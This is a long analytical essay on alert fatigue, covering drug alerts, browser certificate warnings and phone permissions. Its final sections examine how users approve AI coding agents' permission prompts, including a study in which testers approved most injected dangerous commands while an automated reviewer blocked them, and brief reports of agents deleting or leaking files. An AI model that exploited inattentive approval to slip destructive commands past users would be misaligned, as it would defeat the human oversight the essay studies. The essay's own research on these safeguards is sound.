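The best-known figure for drug alerts comes from *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review that found doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts, but only about a quarter of alerts for serious overdoses. The figures below come from one of the reviewed studies, which covered 87,789 orders over 11 months.

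| Kind of alert | Share overridden, more serious alerts | Share overridden, less serious alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose | 27% | 53% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's condition | 73% | 85% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 85% | 93% |

Doctors responded to severity, but the kind of alert made a bigger difference. They overrode serious interaction alerts more often than minor overdose alerts. One possible reason is that an overdose alert is easy to check and the doctor can fix the problem by entering a lower dose, whereas an interaction alert may mean finding a different drug.

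Override rates have not improved since. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts, and it lists other recent studies with rates of 91%, 94% and 96%. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that prescribers at another hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts the software classed as "very severe". One pair of blood-thinning treatments set off half of these alerts. Yet *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (2024) notes that health professionals generally favour having interaction alerts, so a high override rate doesn't necessarily mean users want them removed.

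### Justified overrides and harmful ones

Doctors are often right to override a drug alert. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years without trouble, the doctor may plan to monitor the patient's blood, or there may be no good alternative. Van der Sijs and colleagues call such overrides justified and argue that only unjustified ones are a problem. In one study they reviewed, experts agreed with doctors' decisions to override valid alerts in 96% of cases.

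Pharmacists at the hospital with the "very severe" alerts reached a similar verdict, recommending a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Prescribers accepted 79% of these recommendations, although they had heeded only about 12% of the alerts. The comparison slightly favors the pharmacists, because they could pick out the cases where a change was most needed. But selecting those cases is also how to make alerts more precise, and prescribers who overrode most of the alerts were quite willing to change an order when the advice was selective.

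Other overrides are harder to defend. In a study of doses for patients with kidney disease, also in the 2006 review, doctors overrode 48% of the correct alerts. Three studies found that adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of them also assessed whether the events were preventable. One found that preventable events followed 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none. Even at 0.8%, preventable adverse events can add up in a hospital that produces thousands of alerts a month.

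The override rate is a poor measure of danger. A 90% rate could mean that doctors ignore important warnings, or that nine in ten alerts are useless and doctors are right to dismiss them. Someone has to review the individual cases to find out which.

### More reminders, and the same reminder again

Alarm fatigue could come from having too much to sort through or from seeing the same alert too many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these two causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York. The records contained 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

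Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. The share fell by 30% for each additional reminder, so extra reminders may reduce the total number that clinicians act on. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. With one more, that number would rise by 31% but the share accepted would fall by 30%, so the clinician would accept about 8% fewer reminders. However, the study was observational, and clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients.

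About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance of reminders fell by 10% for each rise of 5 percentage points in the share of repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time.

The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and neither did the age of a reminder. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found an early peak and then a decline in only one, for flu vaccines, which many patients had probably had elsewhere by late in the season. These results are evidence against simple habituation, but six reminders is a small sample, and other studies found a decline. In one that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The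 2006 review describes a hospital where overrides of allergy alerts rose from about 50% to 75% in five years.

Timing may explain some of the low acceptance. The reminders in New York usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared then, because they had opened the record to do something else.

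### What reduced the number of alarms, and what that achieved

Many monitor alarms end on their own, so one remedy is to delay the sound briefly. One of the San Francisco units monitored a part of the heart trace that can show when the heart muscle is short of blood. Of its 6,196 alarms for this, 91% ended within a minute, and the usual definition of the condition requires a change lasting at least a minute. In a Kenyan unit for newborns, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms from sensors that track blood oxygen and pulse, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Neither count comes from a trial of a delay, so these figures only estimate how many alarms a delay could remove. A delay would also make every true alarm later by the length of the delay.

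Hospitals have mostly dealt with excess drug alerts by removing the ones they consider least useful. In HIMSS's *Reducing Medication Errors by Revamping MCDS Alerting* (2023), a health system reports that it cut spurious alerts about duplicate orders by 45%, low-value dose alerts by 64% and irrelevant interaction alerts by 72%. Fewer interruptions are a benefit in themselves, but hospitals usually also hope that staff will pay more attention to the alerts that remain.

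A 400-bed hospital in Baltimore tested this hope in 2014 when it stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of drug orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and staff withdrew 7.4% of those orders, up from 5.3%.

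Staff accepted a larger share of alerts after the change, but there is little sign that they became more attentive. The acceptance rate rose because the number of alerts fell faster than the number of withdrawn orders. Staff withdrew 2,884 orders after an alert, down from 3,249 before the change, although they placed slightly more orders overall. For orders with a single alert, acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the remaining alerts were the severe ones, which staff may have heeded more often all along. Staff accepted alerts about duplicate drugs at the same rate as before and accepted allergy alerts slightly less often. The change did spare staff nearly 23,000 interrupted orders in five months.

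Another approach is to present alerts differently according to severity. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two teaching hospitals whose software used the same service to check for drug interactions. One ranked its alerts by severity, with a hard stop for the most severe, and the other showed them all the same way. Across 71,350 alerts, prescribers complied with 29% at the hospital with ranked alerts and 10% at the other.

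For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100% at the hospital with ranked alerts and 34% at the other. The 100% doesn't measure attention, because a hard stop leaves the prescriber no choice. The alerts of moderate severity are a better test, since prescribers at both hospitals could override them. Compliance with those was again 29% and 10%. A presentation slide on the same data, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that the hospital with ranked alerts did better because it interrupted prescribers less often. That is plausible, but the two hospitals also had different ordering systems and staff, and nobody assigned the ranking at random. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, still describes the evidence for ranked alerts as coming from single-site studies.

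Knight and Paterno and their colleagues measured how staff responded, not whether patients came to less harm. Some studies of individual alerts have measured harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review of 69 studies, reports that almost all found better prescribing, and that most of those that looked at patients' outcomes found a benefit there too. Even an alert that doctors override 90% of the time can be worthwhile if they heed it in the right cases. The published results may also be better than is typical, because researchers tend to study carefully designed alerts and disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal. The review mentions two alerts with bad effects. One was a hard stop. The other was meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, and wound infections rose after a hospital introduced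 it.

### A hard stop that worked and had to end

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals, a pharmacist would phone any doctor who prescribed both, but some doctors kept doing it. In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues began a randomised trial of a stronger measure, a new alert (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*). The ethics board almost prevented the trial because its members were so sure the alert would work that they questioned whether it was ethical to leave half the doctors without it.

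Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part, almost all of them junior doctors. In one group, when a clinician ordered one of the drugs for a patient already on the other, the software refused the order and displayed a window stating that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician, as usual.

The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could get around it in two ways. They could phone the pharmacy, or they could state in the window that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians gave that reason only seven times. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said getting around the block was deliberately inconvenient.

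The alert had a large effect on prescribing. When it appeared, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57% of 194 cases. In the other group, the software recorded when an alert would have appeared but did not show it, and clinicians did not reorder the drug in 13.5% of 148 cases. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

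The researchers also checked each month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed. They found four among the 52 patients the alert had involved in this group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, was not given it as a preventive treatment. The other two got their warfarin late, one by a day and one by three days. The records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board judged the delays serious enough to end the trial early, after about six months.

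The wording may have been partly to blame. The window included advice to phone the pharmacy if the antibiotic was needed urgently, but for warfarin it included an instruction to stop the antibiotic first and no mention of phoning. A clinician who took the message literally would not have known that a phone call could get the warfarin order through.

Nobody knows whether the alert did more good than harm, because the trial measured reordering but not bleeding. Strom and Schinnar point out that finding out would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs. The trial does show that a block can change behaviour far more than advice does, and that its mistakes do more harm because people can't correct them with a click. This interaction was also one of the best candidates for a block. Strom called it one of very few that had been shown to matter, and he had still left a way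 around the alert. In an interview with HCPLive, *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, he advised using hard stops "extremely judiciously", such as when a doctor prescribes a pregnant woman a drug that causes birth defects.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Doctors who get drug alerts and programmers who get permission prompts are busy, usually have more information about the case than the software has, and see far more needless interruptions than useful ones. In these hospitals, a single drug pair and a single patient caused many of the needless interruptions. A few rules may likewise cause most of the false alarms in AI agents, and if so, designers could remove many of these alarms by finding those rules.

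Alarm delays are less likely to work in agent safeguards. A hospital monitor can wait 30 seconds before sounding an alarm because an abnormal reading often returns to normal by itself. An agent's safeguard has to assess a command before it runs, because a deleted database won't restore itself.

The finding that most overrides are justified may not apply to AI agents either. Doctors spend years learning about the drugs they prescribe, while users of agents may not understand the commands they approve. A pharmacist may also catch a bad order after a doctor overrides the alert, whereas an agent carries out a command as soon as the user approves it.

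Responsibility also differs. Doctors are responsible for what they prescribe, which gives them a reason to read alerts. Knight and colleagues note that hospitals may worry about the legal consequences of turning alerts off. That worry is a reason to keep useless alerts.

A doctor usually can't switch drug alerts off. In Baltimore, a committee made that decision for the whole hospital. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) found that such decisions are difficult because doctors differ in what they know and departments differ in how they monitor patients. An alert that is useless to a heart specialist may help a junior doctor on another ward. Nurses have more freedom with bedside monitors, and some have silenced or disabled alarms. Users of AI agents often have at least as much freedom, since many can turn off permission prompts themselves.

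## Security warnings in browsers and permission requests on phones

Web users can dismiss most security warnings as easily as doctors can override drug alerts, but they have less training to judge the warnings. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that users had good reasons for dismissing warnings, a habit that security experts used to blame on laziness or ignorance.

### When ignoring a warning makes sense

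Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, compared the effort of following security advice with the harm the advice prevents. Everyone who follows the advice makes the effort every day, but only a few people fall victim to any given attack. Suppose an attack catches 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average user then loses six minutes a year, so advice that takes more than about one second a day to follow takes users more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

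More generally, if *c* is the yearly cost of following the advice, Δ*p* is the amount by which it lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and *H* is the harm to a victim, the advice is worth following only if

*c* < Δ*p* × *H*

Herley compared the time users lose to phishing, in which a fake website imitates a real one to steal passwords, with the time it would take to guard against it. He used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim loses ten hours, the average user loses 2.2 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long.

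Herley judged certificate warnings to be even worse. A certificate is a file that a website uses to prove its identity to the browser, so that nobody in between can pose as the site and read the traffic. If the check fails, the browser warns the user. Phishing sites rarely used certificates, and the few that did had valid ones, so they did not trigger the warning. Herley knew of no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm, and he concluded that practically all of them were false alarms.

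Real attacks sometimes set off these warnings. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) mention warnings that Syrian users saw during an apparent attack on connections to Facebook, and that Chinese users saw during attacks on Google and GitHub. They also point out that some people risk imprisonment if someone reads their messages, a much greater harm than ten hours of clearing up.

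One objection to Herley is that customers who ignore security advice may save themselves effort at their bank's expense. By his own account, American banks absorbed nearly all of their customers' losses from online fraud. His totals weaken this objection because they include losses no matter who bore them. He put American phishing losses at $60 million a year and valued a minute a day from all 180 million online adults at $15.9 billion a year. If those figures are roughly right, checking addresses for a minute a day wasn't worthwhile for society or for the customer.

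That answer is weaker when one click can hurt many people. An employee who lets an attacker into a company's network may expose every customer's data, and an average based on bank fraud doesn't include such cases. Herley also measured harm when some people were already taking precautions, so the harm might have been higher without those precautions.

By Herley's reasoning, reading an AI agent's permission prompts can be worth the time, depending on the possible damage. If reading a prompt takes five seconds and one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a user spends about 83 minutes reading for each dangerous action. That is too long if the action would take an hour to undo, but very little if it would delete a customer database. The customers would bear much of the loss from a deleted database, and they have no say in whether the user reads the prompt.

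### What people did in the laboratory and at home

*Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) tested certificate warnings on 100 people who were looking up information online. According to the summary in *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), 90% of people using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through the warning on their bank's website, as did 55% of those using Firefox 3, which made clicking through more complicated. The rates on a university library's website were only slightly higher, at 95% for Firefox 2, 100% for Internet Explorer 7 and 60% for Firefox 3. In a separate survey of 409 people, fewer than half had said they would continue past a warning.

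The laboratory setting probably raised these rates. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, more than 40% of their participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt therefore collected data from people's own browsers. In May and June 2013, they recorded 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, from users who had agreed to share statistics. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

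| Kind of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings of every kind except Chrome's certificate warnings. Firefox's certificate figure is less certain than the others because it comes from about 11,000 warnings in a pre-release version, while Chrome's comes from 16.7 million.

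Technically skilled people may be more likely to ignore warnings. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. People who used experimental versions of the browsers also clicked through several kinds of warning more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that such users may be more confident in their computers' security or feel patronised by warnings. Both could be true of programmers who use AI agents.

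### Why certificate warnings did worse

Precision probably explains much of the difference between malware and certificate warnings. Both browsers based their malware and phishing warnings on Google's list of dangerous sites, and nearly all of those warnings were correct. Certificate warnings often resulted from mistakes by site operators. Sunshine and colleagues found that such mistakes triggered false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular sites with encrypted connections. Felt's slides *Improving SSL warnings* add causes on the user's side, such as a computer clock set to the wrong date, antivirus software, or the login page of a public wireless network. A browser that recognises a wrong clock could ask the user to correct it instead of warning of an attack.

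Chrome users clicked through malware warnings three times as often as Firefox users, although both browsers used the same list, so precision can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that when a respectable site loaded something from a listed address, such as an infected advertisement, Chrome covered the whole page with a warning, while Firefox blocked only the advertisement and told the user nothing. Chrome users who trusted the site may have taken the warning for a mistake. This would also explain why Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings varied between 11% and 25% from week to week while Firefox's hardly changed. Silently blocking only the content from the listed address would have protected these users without making them doubt Chrome's warnings.

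Akhawe and Felt considered several reasons for the gap of 37 percentage points between the browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings. One is that Chrome did not let users click through on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures leave out sites where people might have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this accounts for at most 15 points of the gap.

Firefox also remembered a user's decision to accept a faulty certificate by default, while Chrome asked again on every visit, so the same behaviour could produce different click-through rates. Someone who left one site with a faulty certificate but visited another nine times would have a rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome's repeated warnings may also have taught people to pay less attention to later ones.

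The number of clicks needed to get past a warning seemed to matter less than designers had expected. Firefox required three clicks for certificate warnings and Chrome only one. For malware warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, but Chrome users still clicked through more often. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on a certificate warning, 84% made the third, so people may decide once and then click as often as they have to. Later experiments that Felt and colleagues cite did find that extra steps raised the share of people who turned back, by 2 to 15% depending on the step.

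The warning's design mattered more. When Felt and colleagues briefly ran a version of Firefox's certificate warning in Chrome, 44% of users heeded it, compared with about 30% for Chrome's own warning. They attribute a third to a half of the difference between the two browsers' rates to design.

Click times suggest that many people hardly read Chrome's certificate warning. Nearly half of those who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left took up to 3.5 seconds. People clicked through 82% of warnings about an unrecognised issuer, the most common error, and 57% of warnings about an expired certificate. They also clicked through the issuer warnings faster. Akhawe and Felt attribute this pattern to fatigue. It could also reflect judgement, because a certificate that has just expired is a new problem on a site that used to work, while an unrecognised issuer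 triggers the same warning on every visit.

Chrome users responded to the particular error, which appeared in the main text of the warning. Firefox showed the error only in a second window, after the user had begun to click through, and the kind of error made little difference to what users did. Hardly anyone looked for more detail. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and no Firefox user in the study opened the "Technical Details". Any fact that users need to make a decision therefore has to be on the first screen.

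### A redesign that people obeyed but did not understand

Felt and colleagues then tried to write a certificate warning for Chrome that people would understand. They removed the technical terms, cut the text to a short sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details, and lowered the reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh.

They tested the wording in short surveys with 7,537 responses. They asked whether ignoring the warning might lead to malware or to a hacker reading the user's email. After reading the new text, 49% chose the correct answer, email, compared with 38% for the old text. Guessing would give 50%. They also asked what a hacker could see if the user ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% picked bank statements with either text, and most thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on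 their own computer.

The new design had a much larger effect on behaviour. It made the safe choice a bright blue button and the option to continue a plain link, which appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". In a field experiment, Felt and colleagues randomly assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to different combinations of text and design and measured adherence, the share of warnings after which users did not continue to the site.

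| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Changing the warning's text alone made almost no difference. When Google released the grey version of the warning to all users in August 2014, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% about four months later. This suggests that novelty wasn't the main reason for the rise, but most users saw at most one certificate warning a month, which may have been too few for the new design to become routine.

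It's less clear that users were better off, because Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings came from real attacks. If most were false, most of the additional people who turned back were avoiding a harmless site. For a similar reason, the researchers preferred that users understand the warning rather than simply obey it. They also worried that some people might not find the link and would switch to another browser. They had seen no such complaints in Chrome's help centre, but someone who has switched browsers is unlikely to complain there.

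### How fast attention fades, and how much comes back

Click-through rates don't distinguish people who didn't see a warning from people who saw it and disagreed. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues at Brigham Young University tried to measure attention more directly by showing people warnings in a brain scanner. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, they found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with each repetition.

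A drop after one repetition is too fast to come from experience with false alarms. It fits habituation, the automatic fading described earlier. But people also need less time to recognise a picture they have just seen, so lower activity does not prove that they would have missed a real danger.

The group also scanned people and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports that attention declined over the week but recovered at least partly overnight, when people saw no warnings. The recovery was too small to make up for the decline, according to a passage from the group's work quoted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018). A programmer who answers dozens of permission prompts each working day would probably start most mornings a little less attentive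 than the one before, while a browser user who sees one certificate warning a month has far longer to recover.

In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) also tested a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time. People paid more attention to it than to an ordinary warning across all five days. Four variations were enough to produce this effect.

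The 2018 work also included a three-week field experiment on phones, in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps. Vance and colleagues found that people heeded ordinary warnings much less often as the weeks went by. When the warnings changed their appearance, adherence fell much more slowly and was still high at the end. This is better evidence than the scans, because people were choosing apps for their own phones. It also suggests that fading attention caused a good part of the decline. If people had decided that the warnings were useless, a new look should not have helped much.

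Three weeks is a short time compared with years of phone use, and people may get used to the variety too. Constant changes could also irritate them. In a statement quoted by Campus Technology (2018), Anderson said the trick is to vary warnings enough to get attention without annoying people. Vance advised designers to show as few warnings as possible.

People who have learned to ignore ordinary notifications may also ignore a security warning the first time they see it. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues suggest this could happen because design guidelines make the two look alike, and they proposed a brain-scanning experiment to test the idea. If they are right, an agent's request for permission to delete a database should not look like its request to run a test.

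### Making people look at the part that matters

A new appearance can draw people's eyes to a dialog without making them read the one line that has changed. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tried the more forceful approach of adding small hurdles to software installation dialogs. Some hurdles stopped users from continuing until they had dealt with a highlighted field, such as the publisher's name. Felt and colleagues report that the hurdles improved people's decisions.

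Dialogs that hold people up may become less effective with repetition, because people can learn to get through them without thinking. To test this, researchers first showed participants a long series of dialogs in which the highlighted field contained nothing useful. They then changed the field to contain information the participants needed. Participants whose dialogs had held them up were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with ordinary dialogs. These dialogs therefore still helped after people had got used to them, although many people could still miss the information if the rate with ordinary dialogs was low. Participants also knew the dialogs were part of an experiment, which may have affected how carefully they read them.

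Hurdles such as a forced delay also slow down harmless requests. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous action, a two-second delay on every prompt adds up to about 33 minutes of waiting per dangerous action. If half the prompts concern dangerous actions, it adds up to four seconds.

### From a list at installation to a request at first use

Phones have the same problem as browsers, with many more requests. Android used to show a list of permissions when a user installed an app, and the user had to accept all of them or do without the app. The list appeared after people had decided they wanted the app, but before they could see why it might need the camera or their location. Since version 6, released in 2015, Android has requested sensitive permissions separately, when the app first needs them. If a camera request appears when the user taps "take photo", the reason for it is fairly clear.

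Asking at first use also keeps the number of requests low, because the answer applies from then on. But later uses may be quite different. Someone who lets an app use their location to find a nearby restaurant has not necessarily agreed to let it record their location overnight.

Asking every time would solve this, but it would be unworkable. An app that gives directions needs the phone's location repeatedly during a single journey, and the user would have to approve each use.

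A model could instead predict the user's answer from their earlier choices and the context, such as whether they are using the app at the time, and the phone would show a request only when the prediction is uncertain. But if people approved the earlier requests without reading them, the model will learn to approve similar ones. The same problem arises in predicting what users will allow an AI agent to do.

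### What the tolerated warnings have in common

Firefox's malware warning stopped more than nine in ten users. It was almost always right, it named a specific danger, it made leaving the easy choice, and most people rarely saw such warnings. Because all these properties were present at once, the warning's success doesn't show how much each contributed.

The evidence for a safe default is the strongest, because Felt and colleagues changed the design in a randomised experiment while keeping the text the same. But a safe default makes people turn back from false alarms as well as true ones, so its value depends on the warning's precision. The evidence that specific information helps is weaker. Chrome users distinguished between kinds of certificate error when the main text named them, but that comparison was not randomised, and the simpler text that Felt and colleagues wrote hardly changed behaviour.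 The best evidence for keeping warnings rare is that attention in the scanner fell within days, while adherence in Chrome held steady over months.

If an agent asks for permission before every command, its prompts will be frequent and mostly false alarms. Designers can still state exactly what each command will affect and make "deny" the prominent button. But that button would probably sway users of agents less than it swayed users of Chrome, unless the agent can continue with another part of the task. Denying a harmless command holds up work the user asked for, whereas a user who leaves a suspicious website usually loses one page and can look for another.

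## How users answer permission prompts from AI agents

A single task in Claude Code's manual mode can produce many permission prompts. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 that they approved 97%.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the share of refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have stopped reading the prompts, the agent may have proposed fewer objectionable commands, or the two figures may cover different users and periods. The company takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, although it accepts that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

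### What a careful reader would approve

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because a careful reader would also approve nearly everything. Write *b* for the share of prompts that concern a dangerous action, *c* for the share of dangerous actions the user refuses, and *r* for the share of harmless ones the user refuses. Then

approval rate = *b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)

If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves everything unread has an approval rate of 100%, while a user who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones has a rate of 99.9%. These rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, whereas Anthropic's two figures differ by four points for reasons nobody outside the company knows.

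A 97% approval rate would prove that users were approving dangerous commands only if more than 3% of prompts were dangerous. If 5% were dangerous, for example, users who refused 3% of all prompts must have approved dangerous commands in at least 2% of them. Nothing suggests that dangerous commands are that common in ordinary programming work.

Users refuse about 300 of every 10,000 prompts, but at the assumed base rate only 10 of the 10,000 are dangerous. At least 290 of the refusals therefore block harmless commands, so users mostly refuse for reasons other than danger.

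### Why users reject plans more often

Claude Code can also propose a plan for a task and ask the user to approve it before starting. Users reject 39% of these plans, according to Anthropic, so they don't approve everything the agent proposes. The figure is weaker evidence that they scrutinise plans more than commands, because a plan is much more likely to contain something the user dislikes.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents about why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the developer requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users can see from a plan whether the agent has understood the task, but they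 usually can't tell from a request to run the tests. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent hasn't carried it out yet.

Users often don't press "reject" when they dislike what an agent has done. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers work with the agent in Cursor, a code editor. The developers rejected only 10% of the agent's code changes and stopped it early after 11% of their instructions, but 52% of their requests for code changes were to improve something the agent had already written. The sessions took place in early 2025 and most participants were new to such agents, so the exact rates may be out of date.

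More recent logs of real work show a similar habit. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they replied with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. (A language model classified the replies, so these shares are approximate.)

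Someone who approves nearly every command may still be supervising the agent through the messages they send afterward. This works well for bad code, which the agent can rewrite, but it is too late once a command has deleted a database or sent a password to a stranger.

### A dangerous command among the harmless ones

Anthropic tested whether users would notice a dangerous command by showing one to 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

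Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). The reviewer blocked it in 937 (89%), including 800 where the testers had approved it. The reviewer allowed the command in 6 of the cases where the testers refused it. The other entries in the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

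| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers therefore added very little to the reviewer. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked and only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for testers to spot too.

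Testers also did worse as they answered more prompts. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more other prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

A catch rate of 13.6% is low even for rare targets. Searchers in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments found 70% of the rarest targets, but searching was their only task. The prompts interrupted the testers while they were working on a programming task.

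### How much the result proves

With 1,053 testers, chance alone would move the catch rate by only about two percentage points in either direction. The study's design and Anthropic's interest in the outcome are larger concerns. Anthropic makes the reviewer and published the result in the article announcing the reviewer as the default for most of its subscribers. The vendor's role in recording the answers reduces the second concern slightly. But the article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or whether they were the kind the reviewer handles best.

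The testers also had little reason to protect the computer they were using, because the code wasn't theirs and they would have lost nothing if a folder in the test environment had been deleted. Research on browser warnings suggests that this matters, since Firefox users clicked through certificate warnings more often in Sunshine and colleagues' laboratory than in the data Akhawe and Felt collected from people's own browsers. People who use an agent on their own projects may likewise refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

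The commands in the test were clearly dangerous, but many real ones aren't. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. In 31 of them, part of the problem was that the permission prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks the same whether the script installs a library or erases a disk, so even a user who reads every word can approve a harmful script by mistake.

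Repetition may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%. Testers who approve prompts without reading them answer more prompts in the same time, so they may be overrepresented among those who had already answered 50. People in long sessions may also be tired, have a harder task, or want to finish. Randomly assigning the dangerous prompt to an early or late position would rule out some of these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the experimenters did this or how many testers were in each group.

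Repetition within the session can't be the main reason testers caught so few dangerous commands, because they missed about five in six even early on. Some may have formed the habit of approving prompts in earlier work. Others may never have considered it their job to read the prompts.

The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the reviewer's score, because Anthropic had earlier measured its false-positive rate at 0.4% on Anthropic employees' sessions. But the article gives no false-positive rate for the testers, so readers can't compare how well the testers and the reviewer distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

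The average catch rate of 13.6% also doesn't show how much users differ. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the average could come from a careful minority who would catch almost every danger, or from a population in which everyone catches about one in seven. If the careful minority exists, switching to an automated reviewer that misses more dangers than they do would make them less safe. Anthropic conceded this in March, when it wrote that the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

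The study is still the best available measurement of whether users notice danger in an agent's permission prompts. It is strong evidence that prompts protect inattentive users poorly. The exact figure of 13.6% is less certain. To find out how much higher the rate can be, an independent team would need to repeat the experiment with people working on their own code.

### What users say they do

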